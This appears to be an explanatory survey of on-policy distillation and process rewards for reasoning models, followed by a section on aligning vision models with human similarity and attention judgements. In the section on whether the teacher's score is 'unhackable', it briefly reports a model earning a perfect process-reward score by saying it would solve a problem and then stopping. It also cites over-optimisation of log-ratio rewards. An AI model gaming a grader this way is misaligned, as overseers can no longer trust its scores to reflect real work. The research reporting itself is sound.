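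In practice, training stops short of the best possible model, so the log-ratio recovers the reward only approximately. It also has the same faults as the reward. If the reward came from an answer key, a lucky guess scored as high as a sound solution. The token log-ratios add up exactly to the log-ratio of the whole answer, but the formula doesn't guarantee that each token's share matches its contribution to success.

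Feng and colleagues compared this reward with ordinary on-policy distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher. Their teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is a small model that other researchers made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B. It scores 51.3% on the 2024 AIME. The student, R1-Distill-7B, already scored 56.7%, and ordinary distillation lowered its score to about 50%. Feng and colleagues then rewarded the student with the log-ratio between JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B, which reflects the change that reinforcement learning made in the teacher, while penalising drift from the student's own starting point. This raised the student's score to 63.1%. A stronger student, Qwen3-4B, improved from 72.5% to 77.6%.

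### Step scores from the same ratio

A developer can also train a model so that its log-ratio becomes a grade. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the reward for a whole solution as

r(y) = β × Σ_t [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

and train π so that r(y) predicts whether the final answer is right. This needs only outcome labels. Each step's score is the part of the sum that comes from its own tokens. If the baker's three lines contributed +0.2, −1.5 and −0.1, the total of −1.4 would predict a wrong answer, and most of it would come from the subtraction.

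On MATH problems, this method beat the PRMs that Yuan and colleagues compared it with and took fewer resources to develop. Collecting more solutions per problem helped more than collecting more problems. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the method further, perhaps because those labels also come from an answer key. It is weaker at locating mistakes, as Fan and colleagues' ProcessBench comparison showed.

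*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a process reward model as any function that divides an output into parts and gives each part a number. A teacher's token scores meet this definition, and even a single grade for the whole output is a trivial case. But the definition doesn't require the numbers to track correctness, so meeting it doesn't settle whether a teacher's scores measure good reasoning.

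### Two sets of marks for one solution

The baker's faulty solution shows the difference. The probabilities in this table are invented and apply to the number after each equals sign.

| Step | PRM label (Uesato and colleagues' rule) | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | Correct | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| 24 − 15 = 12 | Incorrect | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
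| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | Incorrect | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

The teacher's token score and the PRM both give the wrong subtraction a low score, but only the PRM also gives the division a low score. The teacher scores "4" based on the text so far, which already contains the wrong "12", and after "12" the "4" is a likely token.

Both treatments are defensible. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains only on the steps up to the first error, because after that it can become unclear which steps count as correct. The teacher's treatment has an advantage in training, since it doesn't discourage a valid division. But it can give a long solution with one fatal error an average token score close to zero.

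In *Beyond Imitation*, Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a triangle with sides of 5, 5 and 8 and a height of √x. The problem is to find the product of the largest and smallest possible values of x. The height is 3, so x can only be 9 and the answer is 9 × 9 = 81. They estimated how each stretch of a student's solution changed the student's chance of reaching the correct answer, and compared that change with the average KL divergence from the teacher.

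| What the student wrote | Change in chance of success | Average KL from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 81, then doubts its reading of the question | +0.125 | 0.114 |
| Decides that the triangle has two possible orientations | −0.125 | 0.049 |
| Returns to the 5, 5, 8 triangle and to 81 | +0.625 | 0.075 |

In the example from Yang, Wan and colleagues, the part of the reasoning that went wrong was the part closest to the teacher. They chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

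### One gradient, two kinds of score

A fairer test measures, at many tokens, whether the teacher pushes the student towards success. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, makes this possible by showing that reinforcement learning and distillation produce gradients of the same form.

At one position in a solution, let z_j be the student's logit for token j and P_j its probability. Suppose each token k has a score f_k, and training raises the average score, L = Σ_k P_k f_k. The softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so changing one logit changes all of them:

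∂P_k / ∂z_j = P_k × (δ_kj − P_j)

where δ_kj is 1 if k and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the gradient of L gives

∂L / ∂z_j = Σ_k f_k P_k (δ_kj − P_j) = P_j × (f_j − f̄)

where f̄ is the student's average score, Σ_k P_k f_k. A token's logit rises if its score is above average and falls if it is below.

In the ideal form of reinforcement learning, f_k is the chance that the student will reach the right answer after choosing token k. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the length of the output, follows this gradient on average. In on-policy distillation, f_k is the log-ratio log q_k − log P_k. That score also depends on the student's logits, but the extra terms add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. (Armandpour and colleagues call KL(student || teacher) "forward" KL, but it is the divergence usually called reverse KL.)

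In the baker's subtraction, the two gradients nearly agree. The chances of success here are invented.

| | "12" | "9" | "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success after this token | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Push from reinforcement learning | −0.19 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Teacher's log-ratio | −2.30 | +0.97 | −0.92 |
| Push from distillation | −0.73 | +0.72 | +0.01 |

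Now suppose the student writes "so" 70% of the time and "therefore" 30%, while the teacher writes them 20% and 80% of the time. If both words lead to the right answer equally often, training should ideally leave their logits unchanged. Distillation still pushes each logit by 0.47, about two-thirds as hard as it pushes the subtraction. We can't tell a stylistic difference from an error using the teacher's probabilities alone.

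The factor P_j also limits what a student can learn from the teacher. If the student assigns a token almost no probability, the training update for that token is small even when the teacher assigns it a high probability.

### How often does the teacher push towards success?

Armandpour and colleagues compare the two pushes using their cosine similarity, which is +1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. It is 0.997 in the subtraction example. The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each had eight teachers, some of them larger models and some the student itself with worked solutions in its prompt. The questions came from BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice knowledge questions. To estimate the chances of success, the researchers had each student write 200 solutions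 per question, then 45,000 to 200,000 continuations from chosen points.

| Student and test | Mean cosine, correct solutions | Mean cosine, incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, BoolQ | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 1.7 billion, BoolQ | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 0.6 billion, MMLU | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 1.7 billion, MMLU | 0.012 | 0.028 |

The teacher's guidance helps more when the student is heading for a wrong answer, though the gap in the last row isn't statistically significant. A student that is already succeeding has less to correct, so more of its remaining disagreement with the teacher is plausibly about style. Giving more weight to tokens that matter for success raises the averages to between 0.093 and 0.118 on incorrect solutions and leaves them between 0.010 and 0.046 on correct ones.

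All these averages are close to zero, but the values for single tokens vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.83 to 0.91 on BoolQ. If only two tokens were possible at every position, the two pushes would always either agree or be exactly opposed. Each cosine would then be +1 or −1, and a mean of 0.058 would mean that the teacher pushed the right way about 53% of the time. A bias that small can still train a model, since random pushes tend to cancel over many tokens while consistent ones add up, but that accuracy would be useless for grading individual steps.

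The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether it is useful, as its correlation with the cosine was below 0.05. No one kind of teacher was best throughout. On BoolQ, the smaller student did best with itself as teacher and a correct solution in the prompt (0.047, compared with at most 0.018 for larger models). The larger student did about equally well with Qwen3-8B (0.053) and with itself and a summarised solution (0.050). The study covers small students and mostly short answers. On four AIME questions, correct and incorrect solutions differed in the same way, but the teachers ranked differently.

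### Comments, docstrings and swapped tokens

*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback that the student doesn't. It identifies the token in a program where the teacher and student disagree most. In 45% to 71% of cases, that token was unrelated to the program's logic, for example because it was part of a comment or a docstring (a written description of what a function does). The token was the main cause of the program's failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

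Yet changing the token sometimes helped. When the teacher finished the program from that point, 13.3% of the results were correct. When the researchers inserted only the teacher's preferred token and let the student finish, 9.9% were correct. A token can therefore identify the mistake poorly and still lead the student to a better solution.

The teacher's token can also steer the student onto a worse path. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, made the same kind of swap in 512 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, including ones that were already right. Swapping at the point of greatest disagreement with a larger teacher corrected a wrong answer in 9.6% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 9.8%. If the student solved about 57% of these problems unaided, as it did in the paper's main test, the swap corrected about 22% of its wrong solutions and made about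 17% of its right ones wrong. That fits the Apple result. Swaps at random positions helped in 6.9% of cases and harmed in 8.0%, so part of the effect probably comes from having the student rewrite the rest of the solution.

### Learning from teachers that fail

On-policy distillation works well, which is puzzling if token scores are such poor corrections. An experiment from October 2026 suggests that much of what the student learns isn't how to solve particular problems. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers for each of two students, one that had received extra reinforcement learning and one trained much like the student. They distilled from each teacher on one set of 7,000 problems that both teachers had failed and on another that both had solved. The table shows the change in the student's average score on six competition tests.

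| Student | Teacher | Extra reinforcement learning | Trained on problems both teachers fail | Trained on problems both solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Yes | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | Yes | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | No | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Extra reinforcement learning made a large difference, but whether the teachers could solve the training problems made almost none. A teacher counted as failing a problem if a single attempt went wrong, so some teachers could probably solve their failed problems on another try. A failed attempt can also contain many good steps.

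The implicit reward helps explain the pattern. JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning, so when distillation begins, the token score is exactly the change that reinforcement learning made. R1-Distill-7B is larger, but its log-ratio with the student doesn't come from any such training. The Qwen result shows that the teacher's starting model needn't be identical to the student, because Qwen3-4B-RL-Math started from a larger model.

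Yang, Tang and colleagues propose that the student learns where to spread its probability over several possible next tokens. At one point in a solution, R1-Distill-1.5B puts most of its probability on the word "point", while JustRL-1.5B spreads its probability over "let" and "suppose", which open other lines of reasoning. The researchers record each model's entropy at every token and correlate the two sequences. If the student's entropies are 0.1, 1.2 and 0.4 and the teacher's are 0.2, 2.4 and 0.8, the correlation is a perfect 1 because each of the teacher's values is double the student's.

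In the two successful runs, this correlation rose along with the student's scores. In the two failed runs, it started high and soon levelled off. To test cause and effect, the researchers gave one teacher another's entropy pattern but kept the first teacher's ranking of tokens. A successful teacher's pattern was enough to improve the student. The correlation before training also predicted the best teacher for both students, though two students are too few to show that it generally does.

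### Correctness isn't what separates good teachers from bad ones

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Li, Zuo and colleagues tested directly whether token scores track right answers. They averaged the scores over each of R1-Distill-1.5B's solutions. A randomly chosen right solution outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, and 75% of the time with R1-Distill-7B. The averaged scores therefore carry information about correctness. But distillation from R1-Distill-7B failed, even though its scores were just as informative as JustRL-1.5B's. The researchers suggest that its effects on the student at different tokens partly cancel out, but they haven't verified this.

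They also ran the distillation backwards, with JustRL-1.5B as the student. When the teacher was the student's own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, the student lost almost exactly what it had gained from that training. When the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, which performs slightly better than JustRL-1.5B, the student fell to about the same level. This is the clearest evidence that the token score measures likeness to the teacher, because the student got worse while learning from a better model.

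The scores also become less reliable in long solutions. When the teacher took over a student's unfinished solution after 1,000 tokens, it was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student, but only 2 points more accurate when it took over after 16,000. By then, the student's text was probably very different from anything the teacher would write. Training worked best with outputs of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. At 15,000, it became unstable, first in the last tokens and then in earlier ones.

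### Is the score "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines describe the reward in on-policy distillation as "unhackable" because a low KL divergence always corresponds to behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view. This is an advantage over a learned PRM. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, a model earned a perfect PRM score by saying it would solve the problem and then stopping. A teacher that normally solves problems would give that early stop a low probability. A student that matches its teacher exactly will also perform as well as the teacher.

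The claim is weaker for a student that only partly matches its teacher, which is the usual case. Suppose a geometry problem has an elegant method and a plain one. The teacher usually chooses the elegant method and succeeds with it 90% of the time. The student succeeds 20% of the time with the elegant method and 60% with the plain one. It chooses the elegant method in a fifth of its attempts, so its overall success rate is 52%. If distillation first makes the student choose the elegant method half the time without improving its skill at that method, the overall rate falls to 40%. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that such losses are possible even when the teacher is better overall, and that adding an ordinary reward for right answers doesn't always prevent them.

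As practical shortcuts, most programs credit each token only for its own log-ratio and many cut off long outputs, so training doesn't lower the exact KL divergence of whole solutions. The collapse into long, repetitive answers that Cui and colleagues reported happened under on-policy distillation. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that log-ratio rewards are biased by length and that models can over-optimise them, particularly when a developer scales the reward up to push the student beyond its teacher.

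The teacher's token score is "unhackable" only in the narrow sense that a student can't match the teacher perfectly and still behave differently. The score may still improve without the student's reasoning improving, and a student that matched the teacher perfectly would also copy its faults.

### Checking the teacher against results

Several methods from 2026 keep the teacher's token-by-token scores but use correct answers to decide when to trust them. Simply adding a reward for correct answers to the teacher's scores did little in Shi and colleagues' experiments, where adding GRPO to on-policy distillation raised the average score from 64.71 to 64.75 for one student and from 50.88 to 50.97 for another.

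**Filtering by progress.** Yang, Wan and colleagues split each solution at reflection words such as "wait" and have the student finish it eight times from each split. They measure progress by the change in the student's success rate from one split to the next, as in Monte Carlo labelling. They merge neighbouring stretches where the success rate moves in the same direction, then look for stretches that made more progress than others but that the teacher disagreed with more. They exclude the worst conflicts from training, up to 30% of the stretches. Trained this way, R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 35.1 on three tests, compared with 32.6 for ordinary on-policy distillation.

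That lead is fragile because it comes entirely from the two AIME tests, where the filtered student got nine more of 240 attempts right. With a second pair of models, the average rose by only 0.4 points. Without the merging step, the 2024 AIME score fell from 32.5% to 17.5%, well below ordinary distillation, so filtering with a noisy score can produce a worse student than not filtering at all.

**Gating by the final answer.** *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule: train on only the positive token scores if the final answer is right, and only the negative ones if it is wrong. In the baker's faulty solution, the −2.30 for "12" stays and the small positive score for the division becomes zero. The gate removed 40% to 50% of token scores throughout training. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 49.1 on six tests with the gate and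 47.8 without it.

They also reversed the gate, so that training used only the scores that conflicted with the result. The student still improved, from 42.0 to 44.6. Resembling this teacher helped even where its scores conflicted with the answer key, perhaps because the student picked up general habits such as those Yang, Tang and colleagues describe.

**Weighting by agreement.** Shi and colleagues compute the correlation c between the teacher's implicit rewards for several attempts at a question and whether those attempts were right. They then replace the teacher's distribution with a new target:

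target ∝ q^(1 + λc) × ref^(−λc)

The reference is the student before training, and λ is 0.25. In the subtraction example, the teacher gives "9" a probability of 0.92, and the student originally gives it 0.35. If the teacher's preferences match the results perfectly (c = 1), the target for "9" rises to 0.96. If they are perfectly opposed to the results (c = −1), the target falls to 0.85, closer to the student's original probability.

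The method raised the two averages to 66.38 and 53.32. But in about 65% of cases with the smaller student, the attempts at a question were all right or all wrong. The correlation is undefined in those cases, so the method pushes beyond the teacher by a fixed amount. An earlier method that always does this reached 65.25 and 52.34, so the answer checks account for only part of the gain.

Pushing the student beyond the teacher also magnifies noise, because programs usually estimate the log-ratio from one sampled token. Li, Chen and colleagues avoid this noise by extending the change that reinforcement learning made in the teacher's hidden layers, which they can compute exactly. Their students came close to or surpassed the teacher in all four pairs of models, but the method requires the student to start from an earlier checkpoint of the teacher.

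**Weighting by the student's chances.** Sabbaghi and colleagues multiply the teacher's preference for a token by that token's advantage:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Here h is the text so far, Q is the student's chance of success after writing token a, and V is its chance if it chooses the token itself. In the geometry example, the elegant method has an advantage of 0.20 − 0.52 = −0.32, so training discourages it, although the teacher prefers it. If the student later masters that method, the advantage becomes positive. The researchers estimate these values from ordinary attempts and their results, without extra continuations. They prove that a small enough exact update of this kind can't lower the student's expected reward.

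With a larger model as the teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 35.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 32.6% for the better of two standard versions. The gains were larger in self-distillation, where an 8-billion-parameter student scored 52.1%, compared with 41.7%. Results elsewhere were mixed. On a set of 50 biology questions, one student scored 32% with this method and 44% with ordinary self-distillation.

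The table puts the four methods side by side. The rows use different tests and models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| What decides when to trust the teacher | Student before training | Ordinary on-policy distillation | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, three tests | 29.7 | 32.6 | 35.1 |
| Final answer, six tests | 42.0 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Agreement with results, eight tests | 31.0 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
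| Student's chances, AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 32.6 | 35.0 |

The checks add between 1.3 and 2.5 points, while ordinary distillation had already added between 3 and 20. So with a well-chosen teacher, likeness to the teacher alone brings most of the benefit. The checks also need problems with known answers, which ordinary on-policy distillation doesn't. The progress filter works only on solutions in which the right answer appears somewhere. For an essay or legal advice, a developer would have to replace the answer key with another learned grader, which the student could learn to exploit.

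## How can measurements of human cognition train a vision model?

Odd-one-out judgements have no objectively correct answers, so the goal of training on them is to match human judgements. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, matching the teacher is only an imperfect proxy for good reasoning. Volunteers work too slowly to make the far larger number of comparisons that a vision model needs.

AligNet gets around this with distillation. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) use human judgements to adjust one vision model, which then teaches other models in place of people. *Nature* published their paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, in November 2025.

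### Adjusting a teacher to match people

The human data come from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 photographs that each show a different kind of object. A total of 12,340 people answered 4.7 million questions about which of three photographs was the odd one out. About a billion sets of three are possible, so the answers cover less than half a percent of them.

A vision model can answer the same questions. It turns each image into a representation, x, and the dot product of two representations, S_ij = x_i · x_j, measures how similar the images are. A softmax over the three similarities gives

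P(k is the odd one out) = exp(S_ij / τ) / [ exp(S_ij / τ) + exp(S_ik / τ) + exp(S_jk / τ) ]

where τ is the temperature. The more alike i and j are, the more probable it is that k is the odd one out.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. The similarities in this table are invented, and the temperature is 1.

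| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Teacher's similarity | Teacher's probability | Student's similarity | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | Starfish | 3.0 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Fox and starfish | Cat | 1.0 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Cat and starfish | Fox | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.0 | 0.09 |

The teacher model is SigLIP-So400m, which was trained on captioned images. Muttenthaler and colleagues keep its parameters fixed and train only an affine transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b. The matrix W mixes and rescales the 1,152 numbers in each representation, and b shifts them.

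They want the teacher to learn how divided people are as well as which answer they prefer. A single person's choice doesn't show that, so they estimate it with a statistical model called VICE. VICE gives every photograph a position along a set of dimensions, with a margin of uncertainty for each. The researchers draw 50 versions of these positions, calculate the three probabilities in each version and average them. The result is a soft label for every triplet (set of three images). The teacher's loss is

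L = KL(people || teacher) + λ × || W − w̄I ||²

Here I is the identity matrix and w̄ is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal. The second term penalises W for doing anything other than scaling all the numbers equally. This preserves much of the model's original information about which images are close neighbours.

The transformation raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the *noise ceiling*, the best score possible given how much people disagree, is 66.67%. If the most popular answer to each question gets two-thirds of the votes, no model can match more than two-thirds of individual answers. The adjusted teacher covers about 85% of the distance from guessing to that ceiling.

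### Teaching the students

The teacher can now label as many images as the researchers like:

1. It processes the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet, and a clustering algorithm groups them by similarity.
2. A program draws 10 million triplets, each with two images from one group and one from another.
3. The teacher gives each triplet three probabilities, as in the table above.
4. The student trains to lower KL(teacher || student) on those probabilities, with a penalty for moving its parameters far from where they started.

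In the fox example, the divergence is 0.78. Training lowers it mainly by moving the student's representations of the fox and the cat closer together and those of the fox and the starfish further apart. This is the soft-label loss of Hinton and colleagues, applied to relations between images instead of to categories. The loss compares only similarities, so the teacher and student can have representations of different lengths without the extra network that FitNets needed.

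Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried fine-tuning two students directly on the human answers. This almost always made them worse than before at recognising ImageNet categories from one example each, and they did worse than AligNet students even on the THINGS questions themselves. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful models immediately overfit to so few images and forget many of their earlier skills. Students were also consistently worse when the triplets were drawn completely at random rather than from the groups.

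### Agreeing with the majority more than people do

To test the students, the researchers collected Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgements about ImageNet photographs. Coarse questions show images from three different categories, fine questions show three images from one category, and class-boundary questions show two images from one category and one from another. After exclusions, the dataset included 473 people, and five people judged each triplet.

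The table averages the scores of seven students, which had learned from labels, captions or images alone before this training. A student scores a point when it picks the same image as the majority of the five people. The control in the third column uses the same distillation, but with the original SigLIP as the teacher.

| Question | Before | Unadjusted teacher | AligNet | One person against the rest |
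|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

On coarse questions, the scores of individual AligNet students rose from between 35% and 57% to between 66% and 69%, above the human figure of 61.92%. The human figure compares each person with the majority of the other four, while a model is compared with the group's majority choice. If four people choose the starfish and one chooses the cat, human agreement is 80% because the fifth person disagrees with the rest, but a model that picks the starfish scores 100%. The students' higher scores mean that they predict the group's choice better than a typical member does, not that they are more humanlike than people.

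Response times offer a separate check, because the training didn't use them. People took a median of 2.0 seconds to answer class-boundary questions and 3.3 seconds to answer coarse ones. If a student model is uncertain about the same triplets that people answer slowly, the entropy of its three probabilities should rise with response time. Before training, the correlation between the two on coarse questions was between −0.01 and 0.18. After AligNet, it was 0.48 to 0.51 according to the paper's main text, but close to 0.4 according to the supplement. Both figures exceed the 0.33 correlation between response times and disagreement among the five people, probably because five votes are a crude measure of disagreement.

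In an older dataset, people rated the similarity of pairs of images from 0 to 10. AligNet improved agreement with those ratings for animals and cars but not noticeably for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that THINGS contains too few objects from the last three categories.

### What the people contributed

The control with an unadjusted teacher separates the effect of human judgements from that of distillation. On coarse questions, distillation alone added about 10 points and the human data another 13. On fine questions, distillation added 6 points and the human data 3. It makes sense that the human data helped more on coarse questions, because a THINGS question nearly always compares very different objects.

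The human data also changed which images within a category the model represents as similar. The researchers found the 200 pairs of same-category photographs whose similarity scores differed most between an AligNet student and a control student, such as two golf carts in different photographic styles. They asked 49 people how similar the two images in each pair were in content. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet student's scores and −0.12 with the control's.

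On practical tasks, AligNet students did better than the original models in 32 of 40 tests of learning categories from one labelled example each. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify. Muttenthaler and colleagues then compared AligNet students with control students on one-example learning. AligNet students did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, but their advantage, though statistically significant, was much smaller than it was over the original models. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that the gains are "in large part due to the teacher model and our distillation method".

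A Max Planck Society press release, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), reports relative improvements of 25% to 150% on practical tasks and "no loss in performance". But most of the improvement in one-example learning would have happened without the human judgements, and SigLIP students got slightly worse at recognising corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of objects.

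Training on human-like similarities can't replace ordinary training. A network trained from random parameters on AligNet's triplets alone scored about 27% in the one-example ImageNet test, while a SigLIP model of the same size scored 56%.

A later study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), compared nine AligNet models with their originals. On average, the AligNet models predicted 57.9% of human odd-one-out choices, up from 48.0% for the originals. They also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, with an average correlation of 0.404, up from 0.352. Because the comparison is with the original models, distillation itself may account for part of both gains.

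### Votes on labels, and similarity in context

A more direct way to get soft labels from people is to count votes. In 2019 Joshua Peterson and colleagues released CIFAR-10H, a dataset of about 511,000 votes from people who sorted the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 into its ten categories. Each photograph received roughly 50 votes. Networks trained on these split votes did better on photographs from other collections, and on images altered to fool them, than networks trained on the original labels. The method needs no statistical model like VICE, but collecting 50 votes per image would be very expensive for a collection the size of ImageNet.

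Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, used a limited number of human judgements to cover 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Participants saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Most random sets of nine would be uninformative, because few people have a settled view on which unrelated objects are more alike. An algorithm therefore used the answers so far to choose the sets expected to reduce its uncertainty most. The dataset contains 384,277 of these trials from 5,572 people.

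The image in the middle also provides a context, which AligNet ignores. People may group a beer bottle with cigarettes because both have age limits, or with a soft drink because both are beverages. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, turned the trials into odd-one-out questions in which the central image sets the context. They replaced the fixed dot product with

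S_ij = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

where a small trained network works out the matrix A_c from the context image c. In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model without context groups the two vehicles and leaves out the dog. When the context is a deer, people leave out the canoe, and so does the context-sensitive model. Context improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version without it, and it helped AligNet models as well as ordinary ones. One fixed set of similarities therefore can't capture everything about how people compare images, however well a developer aligns it.

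### When human alignment helps and when it hurts

*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested human alignment on a wider range of tasks, using NIGHTS, a dataset of about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. Each triplet has a reference image and two variations that show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference. The dataset keeps only triplets with 6 to 10 unanimous votes, so its labels contain none of the disagreement that AligNet tries to preserve.

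The loss pushes the two distances apart until they differ by a margin of 0.05:

L = max(0, 0.05 − (d_other − d_chosen))

Here d_chosen is the distance from the reference to the variation people chose, and d_other is the distance to the other variation. If the distances are 0.28 and 0.30, the loss is 0.03. Once the gap between the distances reaches 0.05, the triplet has no further effect on training.

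Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned up to six models or combinations of models this way and compared each with its original version. The table counts every combination of model, test and score.

| Task | Comparisons in which alignment helped |
|---|---|
| Finding the same item of clothing in another photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
| Outlining objects | 16 of 20 |
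| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 |

Five of the seven gains in classification were on one test, reading house numbers. Some of the losses were large, such as the fall in OpenCLIP's accuracy at identifying breeds of cats and dogs from 90.4% to 83.7%. A likely reason is that two breeds can look very similar to a person, so training on overall resemblance blurs the distinction the classifier needs. The same training would make a model more sensitive to the number of objects, because many NIGHTS triplets vary it.

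The kind of judgement also matters. The researchers repeated the training with equal numbers of triplets from three other sources. Training on THINGS made the models worse overall at counting and clothing retrieval. Triplets of small, distorted image patches and triplets built from ImageNet's category labels made little difference. Training on NIGHTS helped retrieval most after a small number of steps, and part of the benefit disappeared after about 1,000.

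The THINGS result does not necessarily contradict AligNet, because the two studies used the dataset differently. Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned their models directly on it, which Muttenthaler and colleagues also found harmful. AligNet applies the human answers to a protected teacher, then trains students on a much larger set of images. The tests also differed. AligNet's tests mostly involve classification, which should benefit from knowing that a lizard is an animal, but that knowledge is little help in counting objects.

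Broad categories may also make models easier for people to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people predicted where in a new image a model's internal feature would respond, or described what the feature represents. The analysis covers 13,400 answers from 377 people. Models whose similarities matched people's broad categories had more understandable features, while a match on fine perceptual detail had no such link. This is a correlation across only six models, so it doesn't show that training on human judgements would make a model more understandable.

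### Maps of where people look

Besides similarity judgements, which record what people conclude about images, some datasets record which parts of an image people use. In ClickMe, an online game, players mark the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising the object in it. The game produced nearly half a million maps of these parts for ImageNet photographs.

Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, trained networks on such maps. Their method, the neural harmonizer, calculates which pixels most affect the network's answer and compares the result with the human map. In simplified form, the loss is

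L = classification loss + λ × || network's map − people's map ||²

so the network has to give the right answer and base it on roughly the same parts of the image as people do.

The harmonized networks kept their accuracy and matched people best. They also matched people better on data from a second game and in new experiments on human recognition, which suggests that they learned more than the habits of ClickMe players.

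In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) used a different record of attention, the SALICON dataset, in which people moved a mouse over a blurred image to sharpen the part they wanted to see. Knights distilled the resulting attention maps into a vision transformer, changing only the parameters that control its attention, and trained a control model on the same maps matched to the wrong images. The first two rows of the table show how much more attention falls on living things than on objects, and on small objects than on large ones. Entropy measures how widely attention spreads over the image.

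| | People | Original model | Mismatched maps | Correct maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for living things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Preference for small objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Entropy, in bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Every measure moved towards the human value, and accuracy on three classification tests didn't change. But the shifts were small, with training closing about 43% of the gap for small objects, 14% for living things and 10% for entropy. The mismatched maps produced half of the change for living things, perhaps because they still reflect general viewing habits, such as looking near the centre of a picture.

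The "no cost" in the title also applies to only one kind of network. When Knights tried an equivalent procedure on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation between its attention and people's fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights suggests that a transformer stores information about where to look separately from information about objects, so training can change one without damaging the other. That is plausible, but the convolutional network didn't learn the maps it trained on, so the procedure may have suited it badly.

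### Do better models become more human-like anyway?

Early evidence suggested that vision models do not come to see more as people do just by becoming more accurate, which is a reason to train them on human data. Roads and Love found that models with better benchmark scores did not match human similarity judgements any better. Fel and colleagues found that alignment with human strategies fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that this trade-off appeared in all three of their datasets.

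Results from 2026 are more mixed. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on a task about how people group visual elements. It measured error consistency, which is how much more often two observers succeed or fail on the same trials than their overall accuracy would predict. A person and a model can have equal scores but make quite different mistakes, as can two people.

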